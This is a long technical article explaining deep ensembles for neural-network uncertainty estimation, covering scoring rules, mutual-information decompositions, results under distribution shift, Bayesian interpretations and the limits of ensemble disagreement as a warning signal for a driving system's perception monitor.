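A scoring rule grades a predicted probability against the actual outcome. It is proper if the true probabilities get a better average score than any others. Suppose that 70 percent of the distant figures that look like either a child or a bollard are children. Under the negative log-likelihood, a network that gives "child" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.611. The penalty is higher at 0.5 (0.693) and at 0.9 (0.765), so training favours the true probability. A penalty equal to one minus the probability of the correct class would not be proper. Its average falls from 0.42 at a probability of 0.7 to 0.30 at a probability of 1, so training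 would favour an overconfident network.

Most classifiers already meet this condition because they are trained with the negative log-likelihood. The Brier score is also proper. It averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others).

Adversarial examples are training pictures with small changes that raise the network's loss. To make one, the training program shifts each pixel by 1 percent of its range, making it brighter or darker depending on which would increase the loss. The network then trains on both versions of the picture with the same label, which smooths its predictions around the training data. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, adversarial training helped on handwritten digits for every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank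 as they added members. It made no significant difference on their regression tasks, so they treat it as optional.

### Why resampling the data hurt

An older way to make the members differ is bagging, in which each member trains on its own random sample of the training set. The program draws as many examples as the set contains but puts each one back after drawing it, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. With $N$ examples, the chance that a given one appears at least once is

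$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

when $N$ is large. A member trained on a resampled version of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, would therefore see only about 31,600 different ones.

The members of a good ensemble are individually accurate, and their errors are not strongly correlated. Bagging makes the errors less correlated but also makes the members somewhat less accurate. This trade-off is worthwhile for learning methods that always reach the same solution on the same data, because their ensemble members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, so bagging leaves each network with less data for little benefit. Bagging made the results worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments, and they note that Lee and colleagues had independently found the same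 when trying to improve accuracy.

### What averaging does to the score

With $M$ members, the ensemble's probability for class $y$ given input $x$ is

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$. Suppose one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their penalties are 0.105 and 2.303, an average of 1.204. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a penalty of only 0.693. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, points out that this holds in general. By a theorem known as Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ensemble beats its best member, although ensembles often do in practice.

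Averaging also lowers confidence. The ensemble's softmax score can't be higher than the average of the members' scores, and it is lower whenever the members favour different classes. This helps if the members are overconfident. But ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so if the members' scores are already too low, as ConvNeXt's were on ImageNet, averaging probably widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Engineers therefore need to check the ensemble's calibration, not just its members'.

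### Predicting a number

Some networks predict a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, instead of a class. This task is called regression. A network trained in the usual way to minimise squared error outputs only its best estimate. In the deep ensemble recipe, each member outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

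where $y$ is the true value. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from a constant. A member can reduce the second term by predicting a large variance, but the first term then grows, so the best strategy is to predict a variance that matches the actual errors.

The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means. Its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

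which equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose three members estimate the distance as 20, 22 and 27 metres, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble's mean is 23 metres. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the three means is 8.67, so the combined variance is 12.67. The standard deviation is 3.6 metres, compared with 2 metres for each member alone.

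A common shortcut is to train the members on squared error and measure uncertainty only by the spread of their predictions, which leaves out the noise in the data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks that predict a song's release year, intervals that should have contained the true year 80 percent of the time contained it only 20 percent of the time. On Boston house prices, the shortcut gave a negative log-likelihood of 17.28, compared with 2.55 for a single network that predicted its own variance and 2.41 for five such networks. Most of that improvement came from learning the variance.

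### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

For classifiers, the usual way to separate the two parts of the uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, if all $K$ classes have equal shares. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, set out the calculation:

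$$\underbrace{H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the individual members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between the two, $I$, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

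Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes $I$ as the mutual information between the predicted class and the index of the ensemble member. If we pick a member at random and draw a class according to its probabilities, $I$ measures how much, on average, knowing the member would help us guess the class. If all members give the same probabilities, knowing the member doesn't help, so $I$ is zero.

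The table works through four cases with two classes and four members.

| Members' probabilities for the first class | Average | Total (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

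In the top two rows the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. In the top row every member's prediction is split between the two answers, as with the distant figure that could be a child or a bollard. In the second row two members give a probability of 0.99 to one answer, and the other two give 0.99 to the opposite answer. Each of these four predictions has an entropy of 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644 = 0.081 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits.

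In the row with 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the members differ noticeably, but mutual information is low because they all favour the same class. The bottom row has almost no uncertainty of either kind. An ensemble would measure equally little uncertainty if all four members confidently labelled the tiger as a person. Disagreement between members also tends to shrink as networks get larger.

The two parts of the uncertainty call for different responses. Thuy and Benoit describe systems that send uncertain pictures to a human expert, and others that use epistemic uncertainty to choose which pictures people label next. New labels are most useful where the ensemble members disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between the two parts a modelling convention because it depends on the model and its inputs.

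### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared their ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. On ten regression data sets, they used ensembles of five small networks, each with a single hidden layer. The ensemble had a lower average negative log-likelihood than dropout on eight of the ten, although two of those leads were well within the margins of error. On a data set about the energy use of buildings, it scored 1.38 and dropout scored 1.99. But the ensemble's typical prediction error was higher on eight of the ten data sets. The researchers suggest this is because their loss rewards good uncertainty estimates as well as accurate means.

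On ImageNet they measured how the results depended on the number of members:

| Members | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Going from one member to five lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.150, and the next five members lowered it by only another 0.020.

They then tested the ensembles on classes missing from training. Networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, networks trained on house numbers on the objects and animals of CIFAR-10, and networks trained on ImageNet's dogs on its other pictures. Ideally, the averaged prediction would have low entropy on the known classes and high entropy on the unknown ones. On the letters, adding ensemble members raised the entropy much faster than adding dropout samples did. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy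 near zero, which means it assigned nearly all the probability to a single digit. When digits and letters were mixed, dropout made many errors even among its most confident predictions, and the ensemble made far fewer.

The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. The ensemble therefore responded to how much a picture looked like a known class, and its members may not disagree about an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one. These tests also used very different sets of pictures. The results are mostly graphs of entropy and confidence, so they don't show how many strange objects a monitor would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

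### Performance under increasing shift

Pictures taken in rain or fog differ from ordinary ones without being completely foreign. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared how an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian methods handle such intermediate cases in images, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 80 distorted versions of the test pictures, covering 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

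The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across these distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
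| CIFAR-10, dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every picture, whereas an ensemble's confidence can fall on individual pictures when its members start to disagree. Even so, every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the shift increased.

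An ensemble has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. Under medium and strong shifts, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. The test is only partial, because doubling the filters adds far fewer weights than using an ensemble does. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

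The ensemble was not the best method in every test. On handwritten digits, the most robust method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, but it was hard to get working on larger tasks. On the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing entries at random. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they had replaced more than 60 percent of the entries, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction at all. The ensemble was not always best on unfamiliar inputs either. On pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the CIFAR-10 network the highest entropy of any method.

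The genomics test better shows how hard the problem can be. The networks learned to classify DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Ensembles clearly did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the predictions with a score of at least 0.9 were correct.

### What later comparisons found

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats part of this test with a newer network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles again had the best accuracy, calibration and separation of familiar from unfamiliar pictures, with an AUROC of 0.92 for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. At the strongest level of distortion, however, they were right only 57.5 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.206, so their scores would still have been badly misleading if taken at face value in a monitor.

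*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library, reports similar results for text. An ensemble gave the best overall results when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. To save computation, its three members shared one pretrained language model and differed only in their final classifiers, so the result is weaker evidence about fully independent networks.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tests networks that work on graphs, which are sets of linked data such as users and the connections between them. Ensembles of five gave only small improvements over a single network, both on ordinary data and on parts of the graph with a different pattern of links. Engineers using a different kind of network from those in the image tests therefore need to measure the benefit before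 committing to five copies.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. They also rate some methods that need much less computation among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods run one network once and measure how far an input is from the training data. The benchmarks behind such rankings usually cover only one way of representing uncertainty, as *probly* (2026) points out, so the rankings may not hold for other representations.

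### Why random starts lead to different networks

It is surprising that random starting weights are enough to make the members differ, since all the members have the same design, data and loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for the reason in the loss landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the training loss is its height. Training moves downhill from a random location and ends in a valley. A large network has many valleys of about equal depth, and the networks at the bottom of them can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs.

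Two networks can have different weights and still give the same answers. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights. Versions of a network saved during a single training run gave similar predictions, while networks trained from different random starts had almost unrelated weights and differed much more in their predictions.

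They also made variants of a trained network in four ways. They switched off random units, moved the weights in random directions, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. Some variants had very different weights from the original but made similar predictions. Variants whose predictions differed more were less accurate. Independently trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and difference in predictions, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

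Independent networks disagreed clearly more than the variants did on unfamiliar pictures. Fort and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to CIFAR-10 networks and measured disagreement with a quantity proportional to mutual information. Independent networks scored 0.384, variants made by moving in random directions scored 0.155, and those drawn from the two bell-shaped distributions scored 0.087 and 0.034. This greater disagreement probably explains much of the ensembles' lead in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, because averaging networks that all make the same confident mistake doesn't reduce the confidence.

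Fort and colleagues also separated the two sources of randomness in training, the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the starting weights affected the predictions more, but changing both had a larger effect than changing either alone. Even independently trained networks shared some of their mistakes, because they disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. For example, two networks with ten classes that were each right 90 percent of the time and made unrelated errors would give different labels to about 19 percent of pictures.

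### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Bayesian statistics offers a more formal account of what a set of networks should represent. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights before training. The training data turn this into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights $w$:

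$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w) \, p(w \mid D) \, dw$$

where $D$ is the training data and $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. A deep ensemble replaces it with an average over a few trained networks, all with equal weight.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the models is true and averages over them only because the data haven't yet shown which. An ensemble, in their view, combines models and can do well even if none of them is true.

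Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a deep ensemble approximates a Bayesian average. They point out that its members all have the same design and differ only because the data allow several solutions. With enough data the members would converge on one solution, as a Bayesian average does. They also argue that the goal is to estimate the integral that defines this average accurately, not to sample the posterior faithfully. Adding a network that gives nearly the same predictions as another improves the estimate little, so a few networks from different valleys of the loss surface can give a better estimate than many from the same one.

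They tested this on a regression problem small enough to compute a nearly exact answer with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this answer than variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation that stayed within one valley and was far too confident in the gaps between the data. They then combined the two ideas in MultiSWAG, which also samples networks around each member of the ensemble. It beat ordinary deep ensembles on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. MultiSWAG takes no longer to train, but each prediction requires many more network runs.

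Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, reach a similar view by treating the ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts all its probability on a few points, one for each trained network. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) argues that standard ensembles lack a proper Bayesian interpretation and proposes a modified version. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* objects that each member sits at a minimum of the loss, so even an infinitely large ensemble would leave out the surrounding parameter values and would not converge to the true posterior. But it notes that ensemble methods guaranteed to converge have not outperformed the standard method in practice.

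*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble is exactly Bayesian under a different choice of prior, one fitted to the data, as in empirical Bayes. If the prior can take any shape, the one that makes the training data most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks, and the posterior is then the same small set of points. However, such a prior no longer describes what anyone believed before seeing the data.

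A monitor can use disagreement between the networks even if this dispute is unresolved. Kirsch defines the distribution of networks as whatever the training procedure produces from different random starts. Mutual information then measures how much the prediction depends on which of those networks was trained. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is also a good measure of what the networks have failed to learn.

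## What ensemble disagreement captures, and when it disappears

Using disagreement as a warning rests on a short argument:

1. Where the training data determine the answer, separately trained networks agree.
2. Where the data leave the answer open, the networks differ, because their random starts lead to different solutions.
3. Disagreement therefore shows how much the training data left unsettled.

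Engineers also reverse the argument and take agreement as a sign that the data settled the answer. This inference holds only if the networks disagree whenever the data leaves the answer open. It fails when all the members of an ensemble label the tiger as a person, and much of the evidence against disagreement as a measure of uncertainty concerns networks that agree in such cases.

### More data doesn't always reduce disagreement

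If disagreement measures what the data left unsettled, it should shrink as the training set grows. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* with ensembles of ten small networks. They enlarged the training set in steps from 0.5 percent of the examples to all of them, keeping the earlier examples each time, and repeated this for networks of several sizes. Average disagreement on test images fell at every step for handwritten digits, at 88 percent of the steps for house numbers, and at only 42 percent for CIFAR-10.

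Exact Bayesian averaging would not behave like this. Let $Y$ be the label of a test picture, $Y'$ the label of a newly added training picture and $\Theta$ the network's weights. With the pictures and the earlier data held fixed, Fellaji and colleagues prove that

$$I(Y; \Theta) - I(Y; \Theta \mid Y') = I(Y; Y') \geq 0$$

The left side is the average fall in disagreement after the new label arrives. The right side is how much the new label reveals about the test label, which can't be negative. The two sides are equal because the labels are independent once the weights are fixed. A single surprising example can still raise disagreement, but disagreement should fall on average. Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the problem is the ensemble's poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior, not mutual information itself.

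They also expect larger networks to disagree more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Their ensembles usually did the opposite. Moving to the next smaller network lowered disagreement in 0 percent of steps for digits, 17 percent for house numbers and 15 percent for CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the proof behind the expectation covers only an average over many smaller networks. Large networks also often make fewer mistakes than small ones, so some of their closer agreement may be justified.

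### Conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues propose a training loss that makes the members disagree unless the data persuade them otherwise. Each network gets a class of its own to favour, so a task with ten classes needs at least ten networks. The network for class $c$ minimises

$$L_c = -\sum_{(x, y)} \big( \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(c \mid x) \big)$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The second term has the same effect as adding one fake example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. With this loss, disagreement fell at 97 to 100 percent of the steps to a larger training set and at 96 to 100 percent of the steps to a smaller network.

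More data would not remove all of this disagreement. If a picture clearly shows a car, the network that favours "pedestrian" minimises its loss by giving "car" a probability of 1/1.05, or 0.952, and "pedestrian" the remaining 0.048, however many examples it has. An ensemble of ten such networks would still have about 0.14 bits of disagreement even if the data were enough to determine every label.

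The effect on out-of-distribution detection was mixed. Averaged over all network and training-set sizes, the AUROC rose from 69.1 to 74.2 percent for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, but fell from 88.3 to 86.2 percent for telling digits from clothing. The new ensembles were also worse than ordinary ones at separating correct from incorrect predictions on all three data sets, by 4.4 points on house numbers and by less than one point on the other two. The improved disagreement would therefore not have helped a monitor catch errors.

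### Averages of networks agree

Disagreement can also vanish without new data. Kirsch shows this with ensembles of ensembles, in which each group of networks averages its predictions before disagreement is measured between the groups.

Every group's average estimates the same quantity, the mean prediction of all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Larger groups estimate it more accurately, so their averages are closer together. If the members' probabilities for "person" have a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages of groups of four have a standard deviation of 0.15, and those of groups of 16 have one of 0.075. As the groups grow without limit, the mutual information between the group and the predicted class goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

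The individual networks still disagree as much as before. Their total disagreement is the sum of two parts:

$$I_{\text{all members}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}$$

In the earlier example, four members gave probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, and their total disagreement was 0.92 bits. If the two high values form one group and the two low values another, all 0.92 bits lie between the groups. If each group instead has one high and one low value, both groups average 0.5, and a monitor that receives only these averages would measure no disagreement.

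Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. (The text and appendix identify the networks as Wide-ResNet-28-1, although a figure caption says ResNet-50.) As the groups grew, disagreement between them on pictures of house numbers shrank towards zero, and the AUROC for telling these pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures fell modestly. Kirsch considers the drop large enough to separate the best detectors from simple ones based on confidence or entropy.

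However, larger groups also meant fewer groups, and two averages measure disagreement more crudely than 24 do, which could explain some of the drop in AUROC. Kirsch's toy regression task avoids this problem because it keeps the number of groups at ten while increasing their size from one network to 64. The networks were trained on only four points from a noisy sine curve, but as the groups grew, their averages came to agree even far from those points.

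### Wider networks

Few engineers would build a monitor from averages of averages, but the result matters because wide networks show a similar pattern. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 128 times wider. The table shows the average mutual information on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the AUROC for using mutual information to tell the two apart.

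| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| × 4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| × 32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| × 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by about half, but the AUROC rose slightly. AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank, and disagreement on digits fell even more, to about a quarter of its original level, so the clothing still stood out from the digits.

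A fixed alarm threshold is more vulnerable to a change in network width. On clothing pictures, the average disagreement is above 0.15 for the narrow networks and below it for the wide ones. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.15 and then replaced the narrow networks with wide ones would probably miss many more of the clothing pictures, even though the new ensemble ranks them slightly better.

The ranking can also get worse. Kirsch reports that a separate paper by Fellaji and Pennerath, on what they call the "epistemic uncertainty hole", found significantly worse detection with wider networks of this type on CIFAR-10, but not on digits.

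### Implicit ensembling

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as an ensemble internally. Its layers sum the responses of many units, and image networks often average features over the whole picture before the final layer. If this summing and averaging works like averaging separate predictions, an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason that large ensembles agree with each other. Kirsch presents this as a hypothesis and notes that other explanations could fit the same results.

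If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to extract hidden disagreement from a wide network. Kirsch tried this on one digit-classification network, 64 times the base width. A search selected ten subsets of its units, each of which had to classify the training digits well with the weights unchanged. The ten sub-models disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the search also rewarded subsets for being different, so it may have created some of this disagreement. The entropy of the sub-models' averaged prediction was also worse than the original network's entropy at detecting images of clothing.

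For large pretrained image networks, Kirsch removed the step that averages over the picture and treated the predictions from different parts of the picture as ensemble members. With ResNet-type networks split into 49 parts, rejecting the pictures with the most disagreement improved accuracy on the rest more than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original network. Calibration got worse, and a transformer-based network needed a specially weighted measure. Unlike ordinary ensemble members, one part may cover a dog and another the sky, so they can disagree even when the picture is familiar.

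### Networks that work on graphs

Graph neural networks can agree too much even at ordinary sizes. In computer vision, ensembles typically give the correct answers about 20 percent more probability than single networks do. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compares this with graph classification tasks, where the gain was below 1 percent. On graph tasks that predict a number, the gain was usually about 5 percent, most of it from better average predictions and little from disagreement.

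One task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network. The ensemble had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 2.39, compared with 2.51 for a single network. A trivial method that gave every point the same average speed and the same spread scored 1.37. The ensemble estimated speeds more accurately than the trivial method, but it was far too confident in its estimates, and its uncertainty sometimes peaked at points where the speed was known.

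When the researchers averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had learned different weights that computed nearly the same function. In Fort and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, independently trained networks differed in both weights and predictions.

The study traces the agreement to the way these networks work. A graph network repeatedly mixes each point's features with those of its neighbours, so linked points get similar predictions. All members match the known values, and between known points their predictions can't change quickly enough to drift far apart. If the members fit the known values exactly, the variance of their predictions, added up over all points, satisfies

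$$V \leq \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Roughness is the sum of squared differences between predictions at linked points. $\rho$ is an upper limit on the networks' average roughness, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest roughness a prediction can have while fitting the known values, and $\lambda$ is small if some points are poorly connected to known ones.

For example, three sensors stand in a row along a road, and the outer two have known values of 0 and 1. The smoothest prediction for the middle sensor is 0.5, which gives a roughness of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The middle sensor is linked to two known points, so $\lambda = 2$. If the networks' average roughness is at most 0.52, the variance of their predictions for the middle sensor is at most (0.52 − 0.5)/2 = 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. This limit holds even if the sensor's true value is far from 0.5.

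The bound doesn't rule out useful uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32 on the traffic task, slightly better than the trivial method.

### Whether disagreement adds anything

Ensembles of image networks do disagree more on unfamiliar pictures, but each member also tends to become less confident there. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement adds anything to that loss of confidence. They measured uncertainty as

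$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2$$

which is zero if one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the members' average uncertainty is 0.02, the variance is 0.48 and the total is 0.50.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The variance of the members' predictions was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared only images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. In these tests, members disagreed more when they were less confident, and the shift itself added little or nothing. They show that exact Bayesian inference would still give a higher variance on shifted data in this comparison, and they warn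 against using ensembles to separate sources of uncertainty.

All the shifted data sets in these tests contained the same classes as the training data, in new photographs or with added distortions. The result therefore applies to covariate shift and doesn't show how an ensemble behaves on inputs from classes absent from its training data.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar pictures. Both models improved on a single ResNet-18 mostly on the same pictures, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. For the Brier score, an ensemble's improvement over its average member is exactly the variance of the members' predictions, so the ResNet-18s tended to disagree more on the pictures where the larger network did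 better than a single ResNet-18.

Single networks that do better on ordinary pictures also do predictably better on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same trend for accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score. An ensemble beats its own members under shift, but a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary pictures should do about as well as the ensemble on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the filters of a single network, which is compatible with this trend if the doubled networks were still worse than the ensemble on ordinary pictures. Abe and colleagues agree that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and they still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve predictions.

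### What mutual information measures

Even if the members disagree in the right places, mutual information may be a poor measure of how much is unknown. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, using two-class examples that work like coins. One is the earlier coin with two identical sides. The other could have any bias, from always heads to always tails, with every value equally likely. The forecast for heads is 0.5 in both cases, so each coin has a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

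For the coin with two identical sides, mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. For the coin of unknown bias it is 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as aleatoric. But someone with the second coin knows less, because its bias could still be any value. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the possible models rather than ignorance.

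They also object to splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts that add up to it. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even on a very noisy task.

In their experiments with ensembles of ten networks, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell as they added CIFAR-10 training images, although by definition more data of the same kind should not reduce it. In another test, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then gave them random polygons. The ensemble's estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose, while a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around a single trained network, raised almost only the epistemic estimate. A monitor that treated the aleatoric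 part as harmless ambiguity would have ignored some of the ensemble's evidence that the polygons were unfamiliar.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites this critique but still describes entropy as a meaningful measure for a single set of class probabilities. Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much a prediction's uncertainty could fall with more data. The coins fit this reading, because one toss fully identifies the coin with two identical sides, while one toss of the other leaves its bias largely open. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the figures are mathematically correct, so the dispute is mostly about what "epistemic" should mean. Kirsch's meaning is the useful one for choosing which pictures to label next, but the objection has more force for a monitor, which has to measure how much is unknown.

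Kirsch's defence holds only if the training procedure responds to new data approximately as Bayesian inference would, and the CIFAR-10 results of Fellaji and colleagues suggest that ensembles don't always do so. Ensembles can also be defended on practical grounds that don't depend on the split. Fellaji and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) as part of the evidence that ensembles and dropout perform competitively on several tasks, including detecting unfamiliar inputs.

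### Errors that members share

Low disagreement means that another network of the same design, trained on the same data, would probably give a similar answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right or that the picture is familiar. If the people who labelled the training pictures had marked every parked trailer as a building, all members of the ensemble would learn the mistake and agree on it.

Shared errors can make an ensemble confidently wrong far more often than unrelated errors would. Suppose five networks are each wrong on 10 percent of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, all five would be wrong together on only one picture in 100,000. If 2 percent of pictures mislead every member in the same way, the ensemble is confidently wrong on at least 2,000 in 100,000. Adding members makes unrelated errors less likely to coincide but does not reduce the shared errors.

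The graph study ran a test of this kind, training networks on sparsely linked parts of a graph and testing them on densely linked parts. On one task, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60 to 36 percent. The ensemble still gave the correct values less than 3 percent more probability than a single network did, so its members made much the same errors.

Using different architectures may not be enough either. Abe and colleagues built ensembles from networks with different architectures, and these were no more robust to distribution shift than the usual trend predicted. To count how often members agree on a wrong answer, engineers need labelled pictures from the conditions in which the car will drive.

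## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ training runs and $M$ sets of weights, and every picture has to be run through all $M$ networks ($M$ forward passes). Engineers train the networks once, but the car's computer has to store all the weights and finish all $M$ passes on one picture before the next arrives. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the computer has 100 milliseconds to finish them.

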